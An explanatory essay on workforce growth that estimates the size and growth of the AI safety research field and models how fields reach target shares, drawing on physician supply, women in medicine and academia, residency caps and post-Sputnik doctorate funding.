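# How Specialist Fields Grow Their Workforces, and How Fast AI Safety Research Could Grow

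## What a specialist talent pool is, and the size of the one in AI safety

A specialist talent pool is the set of people who are able and available to do one kind of skilled work at a given time, such as a country's anaesthetists or the engineers who can inspect a bridge. Such pools tend to grow more slowly than their funding. A government or a donor can double its spending within a year, but new people then have to train or move from other work and find jobs, and enough of them have to stay. Medicine, engineering, public health and cybersecurity have long faced this problem. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case, and estimates of its pool range from several hundred people to a little over a thousand.

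### Stock, inflow, attrition and target share

Take the swimming teachers of a town, with invented numbers. There are 40 of them, and that is the stock. Over a year six people start teaching (the inflow) and four retire, move away or quit (the attrition). Next year's stock follows:

stock next year = stock this year + inflow − attrition = 40 + 6 − 4 = 42

A former swimming teacher who now works in an office and would not come back is outside the pool, even if she still swims well. Hours also matter, so if half of the 40 teachers work half-time, the town has 30 full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the part-time work of several people that adds up to the same amount.

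The training lag is the time between a person's decision to enter the field and their first competent work in it. If it takes nine months to become a swimming teacher, the only new teachers a January pay rise brings in before the autumn are people who were already trained. A target share is a chosen fraction of some larger workforce. Suppose the town has 200 sports coaches and the council wants a quarter of them to teach swimming. That means 50 teachers if the total stays at 200, but 60 if the football and tennis clubs also hire and the total rises to 240.

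People who complain of a shortage of swimming teachers may mean different things. A pool manager may mean unfilled posts, because she advertised ten at the going wage and filled seven. An economist may mean that employers are outbidding one another and driving up wages, even if every post is filled. A health official may mean that every child should be able to swim by the age of ten, which would take 70 teachers, and that the town has 40, although nobody has advertised the other 30 jobs. This third kind of shortage can exist alongside flat wages and unemployed swimming teachers, because it depends on what a planner thinks society needs, not on what anyone is currently willing to pay for. Economists have tests for the first two kinds, but no labour-market statistic can settle whether the third exists.

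### Technical AI safety and its shortages

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Some researchers train models to follow rules or to refuse dangerous requests. Others attack models to find their failures (red-teaming), build tools to monitor them in use, or test whether they could help someone make a weapon. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model to explain its behaviour. A modern model produces its answers by arithmetic on billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and these researchers look for patterns in the numbers that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning. A second group in the field works on policy, governance and advocacy.

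Whether AI safety has a shortage of workers depends on what "shortage" means and how senior the workers are. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviews about three years of published material on hiring in the field. Junior researchers are plentiful. Most researchers enter through fellowships, which are paid and mentored research placements, and many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Experienced researchers who could supervise these juniors are hard to find. For generalist jobs in operations, Zurek had only anecdotes, which describe openings with hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. These findings concern existing jobs, but Zurek adds that the field might need to grow very fast to solve its central problem in time. That would be a shortage in the health official's sense, and it would remain even if every current vacancy were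 filled.

### Counting the people

The most detailed public headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), puts the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs in September 2025. McAleese's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The technical list has 70 organisations, of which 67 are still active, with 604 active FTEs in total. Interpretability is among its three largest categories. An exponential curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 gives annual growth of 21% in technical FTEs and 24% in organisations. McAleese also reports growth of roughly 30% a year in non-technical work, but that figure comes from a straight-line fit, which has no constant percentage rate.

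For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and staff publications, then made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. This works tolerably for a small nonprofit that lists its staff online, but badly for large companies. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, the same number as one academic's group at Cambridge. The figures surprised readers, one of whom put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that they cover only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and conceded that companies may have many more people who work on safety some of the time.

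A second count of the large companies suggests how big the gap could be. The companies declined to give Olson (2026) any staff numbers for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). Olson then asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It found 119 at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure.

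The two counts measure slightly different things. Glass.ai included security staff, people who protect users' mental health, temporary fellows and even participants in bug-bounty schemes, many of whom do no safety research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, but again offered none of their own. Replacing the 85 that McAleese gives for three of those companies (xAI is not on the list) with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total to about 890. This is only a rough indication, since the wider definition inflates the total and the missing staff reduce it.

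One commenter on McAleese's post reached a similar figure. McAleese estimated in 2022 that there were under 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 had raised the estimate for that year to over 100. The commenter proposed that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years. If the pattern holds, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's count, or some 900 to 1,200. But part of the upward revision came from a change in method. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size, whereas the 2025 model gives each organisation its present size from its founding. This raises the estimates for early years even if McAleese had missed nobody. The commenter's 50 to 100% is therefore partly a result of that change, although the comparison with Glass.ai suggests that the conclusion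 may not be far off.

Assuming constant team sizes distorts the growth rate more than the total. The model counts Google DeepMind's 30 safety FTEs from 2010, when the company was founded and surely had far fewer. Another commenter, who knew the field in 2015, guessed that it had at most 30 people then; the model shows about 50, which McAleese agreed is too high. The model's total changes only when organisations open or close, so if ten existing organisations each grew from three people to twelve, it would show no growth even though their workforce had quadrupled. This may be why FTEs seem to grow a little more slowly than organisations do.

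McAleese's totals rose from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, or about 26% a year, but the later list is longer, so some of the increase comes from people the earlier list missed. On balance, 21% a year is more likely too low than too high.

No complete count for 2026 seems to exist. Zurek lists a reasonably reliable count among the information that somebody ought to publish, and Olson's figures cover only four companies. The pool has very probably grown, since Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, but how many of them will find work in the field is unknown. For 2025, the evidence doesn't support a range much narrower than 600 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

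### Counting the papers

The number of AI safety papers has grown much faster than McAleese's headcount. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats harm to Black people, counted the safety papers among 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning and language processing, and three cover ethics and society. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), a 38-fold increase, or slightly more than a doubling every year. Part of that increase came from the conferences accepting almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020; safety papers' share of the total rose 13-fold. At 21% a year, McAleese's headcount would have grown 2.6-fold over the same five years.

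A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract in two stages, first with a loose screen and then with a closer reading to confirm that safety was a main aim. The second stage is the least reliable. A different model agreed with its judgements in 85% of cases, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance, though a human reviewer who looked at the disagreements sided with the study's model in 29 of 34. The 6.4% figure could therefore be somewhat off. The trend is more reliable, because the results of the loose screen follow the same curve at a level 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher.

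Papers and people grow at such different speeds mostly because a paper counts no matter who wrote it. A university researcher who works on language models and spends a few months on ways of tricking them into harmful answers adds a safety paper, but is not included in McAleese's total because they don't belong to a safety organisation. The way the subject is defined also makes it easier for such people to become safety authors. Silva's scheme classes research on attacks against image classifiers as reliability, but the same kind of research on large language models as safety, so a researcher who switched from one to the other when chatbots became popular became a safety author with hardly any retraining. The timing fits this explanation, since the share of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 (1.5%) and 2024 (4.0%).

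Publishing habits probably matter too. Silva describes a community that developed mainly outside universities, and the study leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. If people who used to post their results online began submitting them to conferences, the count of papers would rise even if nobody joined the field. The headcount, however, understates growth for the reasons above. The number of people who do at least some safety research has probably grown faster than 21% a year, but much more slowly than the number of papers.

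The estimated size of AI safety research depends on how the field is defined, even more than its growth trend does. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO searches English-language literature broadly and counts work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning as safety research. In a later table, ETO credits authors at American organisations with 11,829 articles for 2019 to 2024, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Silva's ten conferences yielded 2,182 articles over six years.

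Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, drawing on Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, gives the number of different authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, as 9,617 in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, growth of about 39% a year. McAleese's technical FTEs equal 3.1% of that number in 2022 and 2.3% in 2025. The comparison is crude, because it divides full-time jobs by people, many safety researchers never publish at NeurIPS, and both headcounts are too low by unknown amounts. Still, dedicated safety staff may have become a smaller part of the AI research workforce while safety's share of papers multiplied.

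### What share to aim for

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged companies and governments to devote far more to safety, and its proposal of a third is the best known. VentureBeat reported that the October 2023 version called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The press release for that version, carried in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, gives the figure as a third of "their budgets" for major technology companies and public funders. Read literally, that is a much larger sum, though the request can hardly have been for a third of everything a technology company spends.

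OpenAI set a different kind of target in 2023, when it promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team. Olson writes in Mint that the company dissolved the team within a year. Others think in absolute numbers. In the discussion under McAleese's post, one participant cited the Human Genome Project and the particle-physics laboratory CERN, each with around 3,000 researchers by a chatbot's estimate, as signs that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. Another replied that falling short would be much worse than overshooting.

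A company could aim to devote a third of its budget, its papers or its people to safety, and it can reach one of these goals while missing the others. For example, a company might spend $300 million a year on researchers and $700 million on computing. If a third of its researchers work on safety and use a tenth of the computing, safety costs $170 million, or 17% of the budget. If the same people used a third of the computing, safety would take up a third of the budget without the company hiring anyone.

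Papers are an even looser measure, because companies choose what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* opens by warning that its measurement is accurate but that its connection to what it is meant to capture is doubtful. The definition of safety also matters. Bengio and Hinton's proposal covered ethical use as well as safety, so it should be compared with the share of papers on either topic in Silva's data, which was 12.4% of those accepted in 2025.

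Of the three targets, only the one for people is directly limited by the training lag, and it is the furthest from being met. The 373 people Glass.ai counted are 3.4% of all staff, including salespeople and lawyers, at the four companies. A third of 2025 NeurIPS authors would be about 8,600 people, seven to fourteen times the size of that year's technical AI safety pool.

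## The arithmetic of growing to a target share

A target of a third of NeurIPS authors keeps rising, because the number of authors is growing too. How long a specialty takes to reach such a target depends on only a few rates, and we can calculate it with the sum used above for the swimming teachers (this year's stock, less leavers, plus entrants). For example, to grow by 60% in a year, a pool that loses 10% of its people each year needs entrants equal to 70% of its current stock.

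### A specialty that outgrows its field

Suppose a specialty grows at rate a each year and the whole field, specialty included, grows at rate b. Each year the specialty's share is multiplied by (1 + a)/(1 + b). The time T that it takes to go from a starting share s0 to a target share s* is therefore

T = ln(s*/s0) / ln((1 + a)/(1 + b))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

A specialty with 100 people in a field of 5,000 has a 2% share. If the specialty grows 60% a year and the field grows 30%, that share rises by about 23% a year and reaches a target of 6% in 5.3 years. By then the field has about 20,000 people and the specialty 1,200, so the specialty has to grow twelvefold to triple its share. If the field stayed at 5,000, the specialty would need only 300 people and would reach that number in a little over two years.

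If the specialty grows at 21% a year, the rate McAleese's curve gives for technical AI safety, while the field still grows at 30%, the specialty's share falls from 2% to 1.4% after five years, even though its headcount more than doubles.

The time needed to reach a target share is very sensitive to the two growth rates when they are close. If the field grows 30% a year, a specialty growing 40% a year needs about 15 years to go from 2% to 6% of the field, and one growing 35% needs 29. Few young fields have growth estimates accurate to within five percentage points, so a forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

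A specialty also cannot outgrow its field forever. In the first example, suppose that 10% of people leave both the specialty and the field each year, and that nobody moves between specialties. The specialty then takes in 70 people a year for every 100 it has, and the field takes in 40. The specialty's share of all entrants therefore has to be 1.75 times its share of the existing workforce, which is 3.5% of entrants at the start and 10.5% when it reaches its target. If it grew to 57% of the field, it would need every entrant to keep growing at the same rate.

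### A fixed fraction of entrants

Often it makes more sense to assume that a group makes up a constant fraction p of the people who enter a field. Let the field have N people, grow at rate g and lose a fraction d of its people each year. It needs d × N entrants to replace the leavers and another g × N to grow. If members of the group leave at the same rate as everyone else, the group's share s changes as follows:

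next year's s = (s × (1 − d) + p × (g + d)) / (1 + g)

Subtracting p from both sides gives something simpler:

next year's s − p = (s − p) × (1 − d)/(1 + g)

So the distance between the group's share of the stock and its share of entrants shrinks every year by the factor (1 − d)/(1 + g). That factor is just the fraction of next year's workforce who are already there this year. The more newcomers there are, the faster they dilute the old mix. The time to reach a target is

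T = ln((p − s0)/(p − s*)) / ln((1 + g)/(1 − d))

With half of all entrants from the group, the time it takes to go from 10% to 40% of the workforce varies enormously:

| Attrition a year | Growth a year | Next year's workforce already there | Years from 10% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 96% | 34 |
| 10% | 1% | 89% | 12 |
| 3% | 30% | 75% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 30% | 69% | 3.8 |

The top row resembles an old profession with long careers, and the bottom row resembles a young field that is growing quickly. A young field can change its composition within a few years if its experienced people can guide that many newcomers.

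The share approaches p more and more slowly and never reaches it. In the profession in the top row, going from 40% to 49% takes another 57 years. A target above p can never be met.

### Women in American medicine

The best-documented test of this arithmetic comes from professions that used to admit few women. Women's share of the workforce rises much later than their share of entering classes, a delay that researchers call demographic inertia.

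In 2025–26 women made up 57.2% of applicants to American medical schools and 55.0% of new students, the seventh year in a row that they were the majority of both, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Their share of the physician workforce is much lower. Becker's Hospital Review, reporting AAMC data, puts it at 28.3% in 2007 and 36.3% in 2019, and its *47% of physicians are 55 or older* gives 37.1% for 2021. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025), from the Federation of State Medical Boards, gives 39%, but for a slightly different group, everyone with an active licence. From 2010 to 2024 the number of licensed physicians grew by 27% and the number of women among them by 65%, so women must have been about 30% of the total in 2010.

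These numbers fit the formula reasonably well. Between 2007 and 2019, the gap between women's share of physicians and 50% shrank from 21.7 percentage points to 13.7, or by 3.8% a year. The FSMB figures imply that the workforce grew by about 1.7% a year, which leaves about 2% a year for attrition if half of the physicians who entered in that period were women. If only 47% were, attrition comes out nearer 3%. Either rate is believable, since most physicians stay until they retire, and with 40-year careers about 2.5% retire each year. The check is weak, though, because the share of women among entrants is an assumption. The share among American students is only a guide to it, because 23% of licensed physicians graduated from medical schools abroad and students take years to become physicians.

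If women make up 55% of entrants from 2021 and turnover continues at the same pace, they would reach half of active physicians in about 2050, some three decades after they became the majority of students. A straight line through the figures for 2007 and 2019 reaches half in 2040.

The average also covers very different specialties. Women were 65% of paediatricians in 2021 but only 5.9% of physicians in the specialty with the fewest women, so p and the timetable differ by specialty.

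### Retirement and age

The formula gives everyone the same chance of leaving in any year, but real careers end at about the same age. In a workforce of constant size whose members all stay for 33 years and are evenly spread over those years, about 3% leave annually, always the longest-serving members. If half of all entrants belong to the group, its share rises from 10% to 40% in 25 years and reaches exactly 50% after 33 years, when everyone from the original workforce has retired. If the same 3% attrition is spread at random over all ages, reaching 40% takes 46 years. The formula therefore overestimates how long the change takes in professions that people leave mainly by retiring. It is more accurate for young fields that people leave at any age.

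An uneven age structure can also speed up or delay the change. In 2021, 46.7% of active American physicians were 55 or older, up from 37.6% in 2007. As that generation retires, women's share should rise faster than it would under constant attrition.

Hargens and Long (2002), in *Demographic Inertia and Women's Representation among Faculty in Higher Education*, included age in their model. As Lawrence and Chen (2015) describe it in *The Effect of Demographic Inertia on Increasing the Percent of Women*, the model began with the men and women in American sociology departments in 1970 and moved them forward five years at a time. At each step, survival rates for each age group determined how many professors remained, and new PhDs filled the empty posts, with women and men equally likely to get one. According to Bakian and Sullivan's summary in *The Effectiveness of Institutional Intervention on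 Minimizing Demographic Inertia*, demographic factors alone could keep women's share of the faculty below their share of the job pool for about 35 years, roughly one academic career. The delay depended most on the share of women among candidates, the age structure of the departments, and the rates of attrition and hiring.

Even an extreme hiring policy can't change a workforce quickly when there are few vacancies. Lawrence and Chen cite a 1984 study by Feinberg of 273 craftworkers at an American aluminium plant, where Black workers were a smaller share of the staff than of the local labour force. If the plant had hired only Black workers and none of them had left, it would still have needed 16 years to close the gap.

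### How much of the gap is inertia

Any employer with few women can use demographic inertia as an excuse and say that the figures will improve by themselves. Shaw and Stanton (2012), in *Leaks in the pipeline*, tested this claim by modelling an academic career as five stages, from undergraduate to tenured professor, in which women and men advance and leave at the same rates. They compared the model's predictions with American data on science and engineering for 1979 to 2006. Any shortfall of women that the model didn't reproduce had to come from something other than the time people spend at each stage.

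In 2006 women were 19% of tenured professors, close to the 18% the model predicted from the earlier share of women among assistant professors. But they were only 28% of assistant professors, compared with the 39% the model predicted from the share of women among graduate students. Inertia alone could therefore explain the low share of women among tenured professors, but not the shortfall among assistant professors. That shortfall was largest in mathematics and computer science, where women were 17% of assistant professors and the model predicted 37%. Waiting would have done little to close the gap, because women were leaving between graduate school and their first faculty job.

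Shaw and Stanton's model measures how much inertia doesn't explain, but not why the women left. The remainder could come from discrimination, different career choices or both. The model also assumes that scientists hired from abroad included the same proportion of women as those trained in the United States, which may not be true.

### When one group leaves faster

The formula also assumes that the group and everyone else leave at the same rate. If they don't, the share no longer settles at p. Suppose that half of all entrants belong to the group, and that 6% of its members leave each year, compared with 4% of other people. In a workforce of constant size, the group's share settles at 40%, so any higher target is unreachable despite equal entry. Fast growth hides most of this effect. If the workforce grows 30% a year, the share settles at 48.6%, because so many people are recent arrivals.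 As growth slows toward zero, the share falls toward 40%.

Lawrence and Chen projected the faculty of two parts of a university in the western United States, which they call the management department and the science department. In the science department, 1.7% of female full professors left each year, compared with 3.3% of male full professors. No women in the lower ranks left. Women were 13.2% of the faculty in 2010–11, and at these rates they would reach the target of 18.7% in 14 years, or in 27 years if women left as often as men.

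Attrition is less decisive than this suggests, because after 15 years the two projections are only 2.2 percentage points apart, at 19.1% and 16.9%. The share is rising so slowly by then that a small gap takes more than a decade to close. The low attrition rate is also uncertain, since it is based on only two women leaving in five years.

In a much larger dataset, hiring affected women's share of faculty far more than attrition did. *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* (LaBerge, Wapman and colleagues, 2024) covers 268,769 tenured and tenure-track professors in 111 American fields from 2011 to 2020. Women's share rose by 4.8 percentage points in the average field, and hiring had more effect than attrition in about nine fields out of ten. Women left more often than men at the same career stage, which left universities with an estimated 1,378 fewer female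 professors over the decade. But most people who leave late in their careers are men, so attrition as a whole still raised women's share in 74% of fields.

LaBerge and colleagues then simulated 2020 to 2060 under different assumptions. The table gives the average rise in women's share, in percentage points, across 11 broad areas of study.

| Women among new hires | Attrition as observed | Equal attrition at each career stage |
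|---|---|---|
| Same share as in 2011–2020 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Share rises 0.5 points a year | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Half from now on | 9.9 | not simulated |

Equal attrition adds only 1.7 points to women's share of faculty over 40 years, while a slow rise in women's share of hires adds about 14. Hiring women and men equally from the start adds less than the slow rise, but only because the slow rise eventually pushes women's share well past half in several areas. Equal hiring brings the fastest progress in male-dominated areas such as the natural sciences, though no area settles at exactly half, because attrition remains unequal. LaBerge and colleagues did not need to simulate equal hiring combined with equal attrition, because the faculty must then reach parity after one full academic generation, apart from some random variation.

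Thomas, Poole and Herbers (2015), in *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, conclude that universities will never reach gender parity unless they remove every gap in recruitment, retention and promotion. This sounds harsher than the results of LaBerge and colleagues but doesn't contradict them. A small difference in attrition is enough to prevent exact parity, but it may lower the final share by only a percentage point or two, which is tolerable for a field that wants to grow from 2% to 6%.

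### When the mix of entrants changes

A group's share of entrants, p, rarely stays fixed over several decades. If it rises by a steady amount each year, the group's share of the workforce eventually rises at the same rate, but with a lag. With 3% attrition and 1% growth, the lag is about 24 years, so if women's share of hires rises by half a percentage point a year, their share of the workforce trails it by about 12 points. With 10% attrition and 30% growth, the lag is just over two years.

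A field can therefore wait first for its new hires to reach the target share, and then for its whole workforce to catch up. WIA Report's *The Gender Gap in STEM Faculty May Persist for a Century* describes a study in *Science* that tracked nearly 3,000 science and engineering faculty at 14 universities. Women were about 27% of new hires, and at the rate of progress since the start of the century, they would not reach half until 2050. The faculty as a whole would then need at least another generation to get there. The 2050 date assumes that a slow trend continues unchanged for decades. The second wait is more certain because it follows from the length of careers.

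### Extending a trend

The largest set of forecasts fits a curve to past shares, without modelling entrants and leavers. In *The gender gap in science*, Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018) inferred the gender of some 36 million authors of scientific papers from their first names. The medical and life-science papers dated mostly from 2002 to 2016, and those from a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science went back to 1991. Of 115 disciplines, 87 had significantly fewer than 45% women. For each discipline, they estimated how long it would take to come within five percentage points of parity.

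Physics had one of the longest waits. Women were about 13% of last authors, who are usually the senior members of a team, and their share was rising by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Holman and colleagues used an S-shaped curve to estimate a wait of 258 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 194 to 383. A straight line at 0.1 points a year would give about 320 years, but the S-shaped curve is more plausible because change can speed up and then level off as it nears parity.

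But the curve can level off only at half women or at a single gender. It can't level off at 30%, where a field whose entrants are 30% women would settle under the stock-and-flow model. The confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape, since it measures only how precisely the data determine a curve of the chosen shape. It also doesn't allow for a change in hiring policy over the next two centuries. The 258-year figure is best read as a measure of how little the gender balance in physics was changing by 2016.

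Lawrence and Chen's two departments show most clearly how badly a trend can mislead. Women's share had risen by 0.48 percentage points a year in management, to 14.6%, and by 0.52 points a year in science, to 13.2%. If those trends continued, management would reach its target of 29.4% in about 31 years and science would reach its target of 18.7% in about 11. But with hiring and attrition rates unchanged, the model projects that science would take 14 years and that management would never reach its target, with women still only 18.8% of its faculty after a century.

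The reason is that only 20% of the people the management department hired were women. Women's share of the faculty was rising because it had started at 10.8%, but the rise would have slowed as the share approached 20%. The 20% figure is uncertain because the department hired so few people, and it ranged from zero to 43% in single years. Still, comparing it with the 29.4% target would have shown that the department could not reach the target without hiring a larger share of women.

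## Long training: degrees, doctorates and medical residencies

Medicine and academic science can't change their yearly inflow at will, because next year's entrants are already most of the way through their training. American physicians who begin independent practice in 2027, for example, entered medical school between 2016 and 2020. The calculations so far do not account for this delay.

### How the delays add up

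Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country with 5,000 architects decides to train more. Its universities spend two years hiring teachers and extending their buildings. They then enrol 100 extra students a year in a five-year degree. Twenty of each intake drop out, so the first 80 extra graduates leave in year seven. The law also requires two years of supervised practice, and architects' offices have room for only 50 more trainees a year. The first 50 extra architects therefore qualify nine years after the decision, while the other 30 graduates wait for a place or find other work. By year ten the country has gained 100 architects, an increase of 2%.

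Doubling the extra intake to 200 students would produce 160 graduates but still only 50 architects. If the offices instead took on 30 more trainees a year, output would rise to 80 architects, and the first of the extra trainees would qualify within two years because graduates are already waiting for places. The stage with the least capacity limits how many people qualify, and expanding any other stage mostly increases the number waiting.

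### American physicians: from shortage to surplus

The United States has expanded its medical schools twice since the Second World War. Forecasts of a physician shortage in the 1950s and 1960s helped persuade the government to pay for more medical education and to encourage foreign-trained physicians to immigrate, according to *Physician Supply and Demand* (2006), a set of projections from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration. In 1963 Congress passed a law that helped schools pay for new buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Title VII Health Professions Education and Training* calls it the first comprehensive law on the supply of health workers. In the early 1970s the government added capitation payments, a sum for each student, to encourage schools to enrol more, according to the National Academies. By the end of that decade, first-year enrolment had risen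 from 9,200 in 1963 to 17,500, officials told a congressional hearing.

The number of physicians responded slowly to rising enrolment and kept growing long after enrolment had levelled off. An Institute of Medicine committee, in a mid-1990s report published by the National Academies, counted 151 active physicians per 100,000 people in 1970 and 245 in 1992. The Council on Graduate Medical Education's *Physician Workforce Policy Guidelines for the United States, 2000-2020* (2005) projected that physicians per head would keep rising until 2015, although the yearly number of new physicians had been roughly level since 1980. The large classes of the 1970s and later were still replacing the small ones that had trained before the expansion, so growth would end only when the large classes began to retire.

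By the late 1970s many forecasters expected a surplus of doctors, and medical schools froze enrolment from 1980 to 2005 in response, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank. The forecasts grew more alarming in the 1990s. *Adjusted Needs Modeling the Specialty Physician Workforce*, an article in the magazine AANS Neurosurgeon, describes a 1994 prediction that the country would have 165,000 more specialists than it needed by 2000, which led to a call to close 20 medical schools. The prediction was based on staffing at health maintenance organisations, insurance plans that restricted access to specialists. Critics replied that members also saw doctors outside these plans and differed in health from other patients. Patients also disliked the strictest plans, which spread less widely than the forecasters had assumed.

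These forecasters were good at predicting how many physicians there would be. According to the Graham Center, a research centre for family medicine, projections made in 1980, 1988 and 1994 all came within 5% of the true number in 2000. Long training makes this fairly easy, since most of the physicians who will be working in ten years are already in practice or in training. The forecasters misjudged how much care patients would want, which can't be predicted from enrolment figures. In 1992 the Council on Graduate Medical Education, which advises the federal government, warned of a surplus of physicians, and in 2005 it warned of a shortage of about 85,000. A student who entered medical school in 1992 and chose a seven-year residency would have been in practice for about two years by 2005.

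### The residency cap and the call for more students

Residency is the supervised hospital training that American physicians must complete before they can practise independently. Its main source of funding is Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. In the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would pay for at the December 1996 level. According to *The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 and the Financial Health of Teaching Hospitals*, the Act also provided temporary payments to hospitals that voluntarily cut posts. Undark (2019) reports that the American Medical Association and the AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, both endorsed limits on funding. Months before the Act passed, the American Medical Association suggested cutting residency posts from 25,000 to fewer than 19,000.

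Nine years later, in 2006, the AAMC reversed its position and called on medical schools to admit 30% more first-year students by 2015–16 than in 2002–03, an increase from 16,488 to 21,434. They reached the target three years late, admitting 21,622 in 2018–19, according to AAMC's *Results of the 2018 Medical School Enrollment Survey* (2019). The 125 schools that already existed in 2002 grew by only 18%, and the target was met only because new schools added 2,094 places. A new school needs accreditation, staff and teaching hospitals before it can admit anyone. Three of the 29 schools accredited since 2002 still had no students when the AAMC counted.

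Most of the students whose enrollment met the target graduated in 2022. Residencies typically last three to seven years, so those in the shortest programs finished in 2025 and those in the longest will finish in 2029. The 2006 call therefore takes 19 to 23 years to have its full effect on the number of new physicians. It would have taken 16 to 20 years if the schools had met the target on time.

Osteopathic schools, whose graduates have similar training and the same right to practise, added almost as many places, although the target did not cover them. Their first-year enrolment rose from 3,079 to 8,124. Together the two kinds of school admitted 52% more students in 2018 than in 2002. Residency posts, however, grew by only about 1% a year, according to AAMC's *U.S. Medical School Enrollment Surpasses Expansion Goal*. That rate comes to about 17% over the same 16 years.

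The number of residency posts limits how many new physicians can start to practise each year, however many students graduate. Few American graduates went without a post, because there were enough for foreign-trained physicians as well. In the early 2000s about 24,000 people a year entered residency, some 5,200 of whom had trained abroad. If the number of posts is fixed and 3,000 more American graduates take one, 3,000 fewer foreign-trained physicians can, and the total stays the same. The Council on Graduate Medical Education saw this as an advantage. It wrote in 2005 that if the physician shortage turned out milder than it expected, the extra graduates would let the country rely less on foreign physicians, most of whom came from countries with far fewer doctors per head.

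The cap limits only Medicare's funding, so hospitals could still add posts at their own or their state's expense. *US residency training before and after the 1997 Balanced Budget Act* (*JAMA*, 2008), a census of residents, shows that their number barely changed between 1997 (98,143) and 2002 (98,258), then grew slowly to 106,012 in 2007. Foreign-trained physicians accounted for 39% of the increase after 2002, so American graduates had not yet begun to displace them, as the larger classes were still in medical school.

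The number of physicians the hospitals produced grew by even less than this, because the growth in residents from American medical schools came largely from graduates choosing specialties with longer training. A hospital with 60 posts produces 20 physicians a year if each residency lasts three years, but only 12 if it lasts five.

It is uncertain how much faster residency posts would have grown without the cap. The AAMC blames the cap for the slow growth, but its members would receive the extra funding if Congress lifted it. Medical schools are also short of places where students can train with patients before they graduate. In the 2018 survey, 85% of deans worried about the number of these places, and 88% about the supply of primary-care physicians to teach in them. A 2017 Texas law, described in an opinion article in The Hill, requires the state's public medical schools to ensure that Texas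 will have enough residency posts for their expected graduates.

Admitting more residents would also have increased the total number of physicians slowly. The Council recommended raising the number of new residents from 24,000 in 2002 to 27,000 in 2015, an increase of one eighth. It estimated this would give the country 30,000 (3%) more physicians by 2020, about a third of the shortage it predicted. That figure includes residents still in training, so the gain in fully trained physicians would have been smaller.

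### Doctorates after Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eleven months later the U.S. Congress passed the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, which authorised spending on almost every stage of scientific education. The Act funded science, mathematics and language teaching in schools, and gave states grants to test pupils and steer the able ones towards college. College students could borrow up to $1,000 a year at 3% interest, and those who later taught in public schools could have up to half the loan cancelled.

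The Act provided 1,000 doctoral fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. Each fellowship lasted up to three years. Fellows could study subjects outside science, but only in new or expanded graduate programmes. Universities could receive up to $2,500 a year per fellow towards the cost of the programme, and they had to give preference to applicants who wanted to become university teachers. The Act therefore paid for capacity and future teachers as well as students, which the medical expansion of the 2000s did not do for residencies.

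*Research doctorate recipients from U.S. colleges and universities*, a table from NCSES, the federal statistics centre for science and engineering, shows that universities awarded 8,773 doctorates in all subjects in 1958 and 33,755 in 1973, growth of more than 9% a year. Growth was about 5 to 7% a year until 1961, before the Act's fellows could have finished, and peaked at 14.6% in 1970, twelve years after the Act.

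The Act can explain only part of this. Between 1963 and 1967 universities awarded about 38,000 more doctorates than they would have at the 1958 rate. The 5,500 original fellowships could account for at most a seventh of these, even if every fellow finished in those years and none would have done a doctorate otherwise. The loans probably brought in more students, but so did research grants. American spending on research and development rose by about 8% a year after inflation from 1953 to 1969. Research funding at universities also grew rapidly, and many graduate students supported themselves as research assistants on grants and contracts. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), an evaluation for the White House, concluded only that the Act's main programmes "contributed to general upward trends", which seems about right.

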